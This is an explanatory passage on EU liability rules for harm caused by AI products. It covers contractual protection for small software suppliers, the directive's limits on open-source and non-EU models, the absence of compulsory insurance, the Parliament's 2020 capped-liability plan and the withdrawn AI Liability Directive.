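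The directive gives small software makers some protection from larger business partners. Suppose a start-up with 20 employees supplies faulty AI software for a household robot, and the robot injures someone. The victim can sue either company. If the robot's manufacturer pays, it can normally try to recover the money from the start-up. But it can't if it waived that right in the contract and the start-up was a small enterprise, which generally means fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets.

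This rule takes account of wealth without reducing what the victim can claim. The start-up still owes the victim full damages, and only the manufacturer has agreed not to seek money from it. The manufacturer can refuse such a contract, charge for it or inspect the software more carefully. American revenue thresholds spare small developers, possibly at the expense of strangers, whereas this rule puts the cost on a company that agreed to bear it.

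The directive covers only some of the harm AI might cause. Individuals can claim for death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files, but a business cannot claim for money it lost in a blackout. Free open-source software is exempt if its developer supplied it outside any commercial activity, although a company that builds it into a product is liable for the product's defects. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can sue the importer or the manufacturer's representative, but a model that someone downloads directly may have neither.

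The directive also does not require manufacturers to carry insurance. If the liable company is insolvent, countries may compensate victims through a special scheme, preferably one that does not use public money. These schemes are optional, so victims of a bankrupt developer could still receive nothing.

The European Parliament had earlier wanted operators to prove they could pay for harm. In October 2020 it asked the Commission to propose strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems. To keep the risk insurable, Parliament would have capped compensation for harm from a single operation of a system at €2 million for deaths and injuries, and at €1 million for property damage and some other losses. Multiple victims would have shared the capped amount. The plan would have made small claims easier to collect but done very little for victims of a catastrophe. If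 an accident had killed 100 people, their families would have received an average of at most €20,000 each.

Instead of following this plan, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It would have helped victims get evidence from developers and, in some cases, let courts presume that a developer's fault had caused the harm, but victims would still have had to show fault. *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence* (Fernandez, 2023) argued instead for strict liability for general-purpose AI, and for the rules to cover non-commercial open-source systems as well. The proposal did not require insurance, but it committed the Commission to consider after five years whether insurance was necessary. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, including the planned review.
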